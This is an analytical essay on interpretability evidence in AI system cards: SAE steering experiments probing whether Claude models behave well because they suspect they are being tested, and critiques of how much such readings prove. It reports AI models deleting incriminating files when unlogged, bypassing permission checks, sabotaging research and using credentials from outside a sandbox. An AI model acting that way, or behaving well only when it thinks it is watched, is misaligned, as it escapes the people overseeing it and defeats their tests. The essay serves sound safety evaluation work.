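The main test used 100 "honeypots", invented scenarios in which the model has a motive and an opportunity for misconduct. In one, it can delete incriminating files during a maintenance window when nobody is logging its actions. Sonnet 4.5 expressed suspicion in over 80% of the honeypots and misbehaved in none.

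The researchers looked for SAE features that had become more active on such scenarios between an early version of the model and the final one. They focused on four, labeled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". None of these labels mentions a test, so reading the features as signs that the model suspects one is the researchers' interpretation. People had also rewritten the automatic labels of all four. Other features that became more active fit this interpretation less well. On a test about financial crime, the feature whose activity grew most was for sexual roleplay, and a feature for colons in data files also ranked high.

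The team then suppressed 14 directions, one at a time, at every token and counted how often the model misbehaved. The directions were the four features, six more with labels such as "living in a simulation or dream", and four differences between paired prompts. In one pair, for example, one prompt was about an assistant undergoing testing and the other was about an assistant having a conversation.

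| Test | Voiced suspicion, unaltered model | Misconduct, unaltered model | Misconduct with one direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 prompts about sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | 0% to a few per cent |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Suppressing ten random SAE features on the honeypots reduced voiced suspicion by less and caused no misconduct. The same control overturned Reblitz-Richardson's finding about a "harm" direction, but it did not overturn Sonnet 4.5's result. However, the random features matched only the ten chosen SAE features in size. The team had not scaled the four prompt-pair directions to the same length, so part of their effect could come from a larger disturbance. It had also tuned the strengths by hand to get the largest effects that didn't garble the output, so the 9% is not an estimate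 of how often an unsuspecting model would misbehave.

In a further experiment, the researchers tested whether the four features' activity on the prompt alone could predict misconduct in answers that didn't mention a test. They drew these from 1,000 answers by the early version of the model, because the final version voiced suspicion too often to leave enough of them. Suppressing some of the features changed the model's behaviour, but their activity without intervention predicted misconduct only slightly better than chance.

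The team also used a method that needs no features. For every possible next token, it took the score from Sonnet 4.5 and exaggerated the difference from an older model:

amplified score = new score + *α* × (new score − old score)

At *α* = 0 this is Sonnet 4.5, and at *α* = 1 it is a version that exaggerates whatever training changed. The exaggerated version voiced suspicion of being tested more often and earlier, including in a scenario that Sonnet 4.5 itself had not called a test. Anthropic took this as a hint that the suspicion may be present even when the model doesn't express it. But exaggerating the changes could also have made an already suspicious model more suspicious.

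Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour is "partially conditioned on evaluation awareness". It admitted that the directions might mix awareness of tests with something ethical, and that the interventions might have damaged the model's reasoning. In one run, the altered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual even when the model misbehaves without intervention. Anthropic also noted that suspecting a test might remind a model of its principles, without any deceptive strategy. The altered model still did no worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage prompts.

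With those hedges, the claim is reasonable, because researchers ran an intervention with a control and reported a test on which it had no effect. The evidence supports the view that suspicion contributes to good behaviour on some tests. It doesn't support an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use, and Anthropic wrote that even a perfect understanding of contrived tests would not be enough for that.

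### Claims in later cards

Anthropic repeated the steering tests for evaluation awareness on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview went further by using the model's internals to estimate how often the model suspected it was being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on that card, puts the figure at about 29% of transcripts in the main set of behavioural tests. Anthropic considered this low enough that, together with other evidence, it believed it had "a reasonably comprehensive understanding" of the model's behaviour in unusual cases.

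The notes also give the figures for single turns of a conversation:

| What the analysis found | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| No sign of suspicion | 83.0% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
| Suspicion in the activations only | 6.5% |
| Suspicion in the text only | 0.8% |
| Suspicion in both | 0.3% |

The model voiced suspicion in 1.1% of turns, not counting any of the unclear ones, and the tool detected it in the activations in only about 27% of those (0.3 of the 1.1 percentage points). If voiced suspicion counts as a known case, the tool missed most known cases, so 29% could be too low. It could also be too high, because false alarms alone could produce a similar figure. The tool flagged 6.8% of turns. If turns were independent, flagging that share at random would mark about 30% of five-turn conversations (1 − 0.932⁵ = 0.30), even if the model never suspected anything.

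According to *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same set of notes, the tools used on Mythos Preview included an SAE trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and a verbaliser that describes activations in words. The researchers also steered the model with directions for emotions, and identified the features that mattered for the output by calculating how sensitive the output was to each one. Feature labels can be wrong, including those that sound like a confession, such as "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" and "avoiding suspicion". The verbaliser may also make things up, according to the notes.

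In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in the executive summary of its card for Claude Mythos 5 that interpretability analyses "indicate" the model is aware that its actions are transgressive. "Indicate" is the only hedge, and it could refer to one feature with a suggestive label or to a series of steering experiments with controls, which would be much stronger evidence.

Anthropic's overall verdict on a model does not depend on interpretability alone. For Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) corrected its summary to describe the risk from misalignment as "very low". By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 had raised the rating to "low" because of things models had done in incidents the company had disclosed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low".

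Tests of the newest models show why Anthropic still uses interpretability. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test with more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most of the tasks could not be solved without escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, also voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model. The drop could mean that the model is better behaved, or that it is better at noticing tests. Anthropic acknowledges that this suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. Its other sources of evidence include interpretability, monitoring during training, reviews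 of internal transcripts and external testing.

### The prediction inside the claim

Karvonen and colleagues argue that statements about what a model believed often contain an implicit forecast. Their example, from a recent system card, is the statement that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". That statement is reassuring only if the model would have left the permissions alone had it viewed the bypass as forbidden. If it would have bypassed them anyway, its view of the bypass doesn't matter much for safety.

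The claim about Mythos 5 implies the opposite forecast. Suppose a model bypasses a permission check in 15 of 30 runs. The researchers add a sentence to the prompt saying that the check is deliberate and nobody may bypass it, then run the model another 30 times. If the model had thought the bypass was allowed, the number should fall to nearly zero. If it already knew it was breaking a rule, it learns nothing new from the reminder, and the number should fall much less. A small experiment can therefore distinguish between two accounts of the model's state of mind that have very different implications for safety.

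In such experiments, the added sentence might also suggest to the model that somebody is watching, and the number would then fall for that reason instead of the one being tested. Karvonen and colleagues recommend testing causal claims by changing the prompt or the activations, but they admit that isolating the supposed cause is often difficult.

Another problem is that researchers often read the activations after the model has acted. If a tool finds "concealment" at that point, the model may be representing that its code hid something, rather than an intention to hide it. Only the intention would help predict what the model will do next time.

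It is also hard to tell how much the tool contributed, because most case studies in system cards don't report what a careful reader would have concluded from the transcript alone. If the model wrote "I'll clean this up so nobody notices", a feature for concealment confirms what was already obvious. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that future cards separate what the transcript shows from what only the tool revealed. This would take little work, since another analyst could read the transcript before anyone runs the tool.

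They consider causal claims based on these tools' output only "suggestive evidence" until the tools do better on questions with checkable answers. They still think the tools are worth using, partly because no other method gives evidence about internal states. Output that mentions concealment unprompted can be valuable even if nobody draws a causal conclusion from it. System cards also tend to focus on unusually specific or surprising outputs, which may be more informative than the average output in CHIVE. And if the transcript and the activations support the same conclusion, their agreement is itself some evidence for it.

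These are reasons why the tools might do better in practice than in the test, but none of them is a measurement of how well the tools do in practice. The paper states that its results neither validate nor invalidate the use of the tools in system cards.

### How far one reading should move a belief

CHIVE also provides numbers for a rough estimate of what "suggestive" is worth. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions gave some support to 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. The ratio of these two rates is the likelihood ratio:

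likelihood ratio = P(clue | claim true) / P(clue | claim false) = 0.47 / 0.30 ≈ 1.6

By Bayes' rule, a clue multiplies the odds of a claim by this ratio. Someone who thinks a claim is 50% likely gives it odds of 1 to 1, which a clue raises to about 1.6 to 1, or 61%. Someone who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9, which rise to about 1.6 to 9, or 15%. The absence of a clue lowers the odds, multiplying them by 0.53 / 0.70 ≈ 0.76.

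| Belief before | After a supporting clue | After finding no clue |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 8% |
| 50% | 61% | 43% |
| 90% | 93% | 87% |

A single reading therefore shouldn't change many decisions. Raising a probability from 10% to 90% means multiplying the odds by 81, which would take about ten independent clues if each multiplies the odds by 1.57. Ten descriptions of neighbouring words in the same conversation are far from independent, so they are much weaker evidence than ten independent clues.

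Even a ratio of 1.6 is too high for someone who has already read the transcript, because the clues barely improved predictions based on it. The typical ratio for that reader is probably close to 1.

The ratio comes from one tool and mostly simple behaviours. It could be higher for deception or for a very specific output. But the investigator's choice of outputs also matters. If one description in a thousand mentions concealment for no good reason, an investigator who searches 5,000 will find about five such mentions, and any one could look alarming in a report. To judge such a find, a reader needs to know how many descriptions the investigator searched and how often the same words turn up in harmless conversations.

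A good intervention could provide much stronger evidence than a reading. Suppose, for example, that suppressing a model's suspicion that it is being tested causes misconduct in 80% of models that behave well only because of that suspicion, and in 10% of models that behave well anyway. Misconduct after the intervention would then have a likelihood ratio of 8, raising the probability that a model behaves well only because it suspects a test from 10% to 47%, or from 50% to 89%. Researchers could estimate the real rates by planting both kinds of motive in models and running the same experiment on each, though planted motives may not resemble natural ones.

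### Who trusts internals, and for what

Some researchers value interpretability mainly because they distrust behavioural safety tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), argues that these standard tests are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing a different aim. Researchers hope that reading the internals would expose such a model. Based on its work on Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic similarly recommended making audits of a model's internals a standard part of safety testing before release.

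The sandbox results for Mythos 5.2 illustrate this group's concern, since more tests of the same kind can't settle whether the model has improved or become more wary. But the limits of behavioural tests aren't evidence that internal tests work well. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current mechanistic approaches are suitable and sufficient for the failures that behavioural methods handle badly. They also list false confidence from a partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability. A company that released a model because its activations looked honest could be worse off than one that admitted it didn't know whether the model was honest.

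Other researchers want to judge each tool by whether it helps with a practical task. The survey calls this approach "pragmatic" and contrasts it with "ambitious" interpretability, which aims to completely understand a model's mechanisms. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took the pragmatic approach when it made SAEs a lower priority after disappointing results. Neel Nanda, a member of the team, had earlier set up the prediction market on practical uses of SAEs.

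By the pragmatic standard, a tool belongs in a system card if it helps testers reach better conclusions than they would by reading transcripts and running more prompts. The activation-reading tools did not meet this standard on CHIVE, but they have met it on some planted secrets. The suppression experiments on Sonnet 4.5 also produced information that a transcript can't provide. The pragmatic approach is limited by the choice of task, because researchers can score a tool only where they know the answer. A supporter of the ambitious approach can fairly reply that a tool might fail on coding mistakes and succeed on deception, but there is no evidence for this until someone finds a way to check.

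Stephen Casper is harsher. In 2024 he sorted interpretability research into five tiers:

1. Researchers assert an interpretation after looking at their results, which he calls "pontification".
2. They use the interpretation to make a prediction, usually a simple one, and it comes true.
3. They do something useful, but in a toy setting or on hand-picked examples.
4. They show that interpretability does a useful job better than other techniques.
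5. They show that it reduces risk more than it helps to make AI more capable.

At the time, he thought the field had not reached the fifth tier and had barely reached the fourth, through a study that extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to expert players. He also warned that exaggerated accounts of progress could mislead policymakers.

Casper's tiers are useful for reading a system card. A statement that features for guilt were active during a misdeed belongs in the first tier if nothing else supports it. The suppression experiments on Sonnet 4.5 belong in the second, because the interpretation implied that misconduct would rise, and it did on two of the three tests. He would presumably want a fourth-tier result before anyone relied on it to release a model. That may be too strict for a card that presents interpretability as one of several sources of evidence, since a second-tier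 result can still add a little to the others.

How much an interpretability result adds to a report's other evidence depends on whether the sources make their mistakes independently. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, objects that the models evaluating Opus 4.8 came largely from its own family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It also argues that the card underestimates how often the model suspects a test, and that monitoring written reasoning misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down. The critique concludes that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. If one Claude model labels the features, another summarises the transcripts and a third grades the behaviour, a reader who multiplies the three likelihood ratios together will be too confident, because one blind spot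 could have produced all three results.
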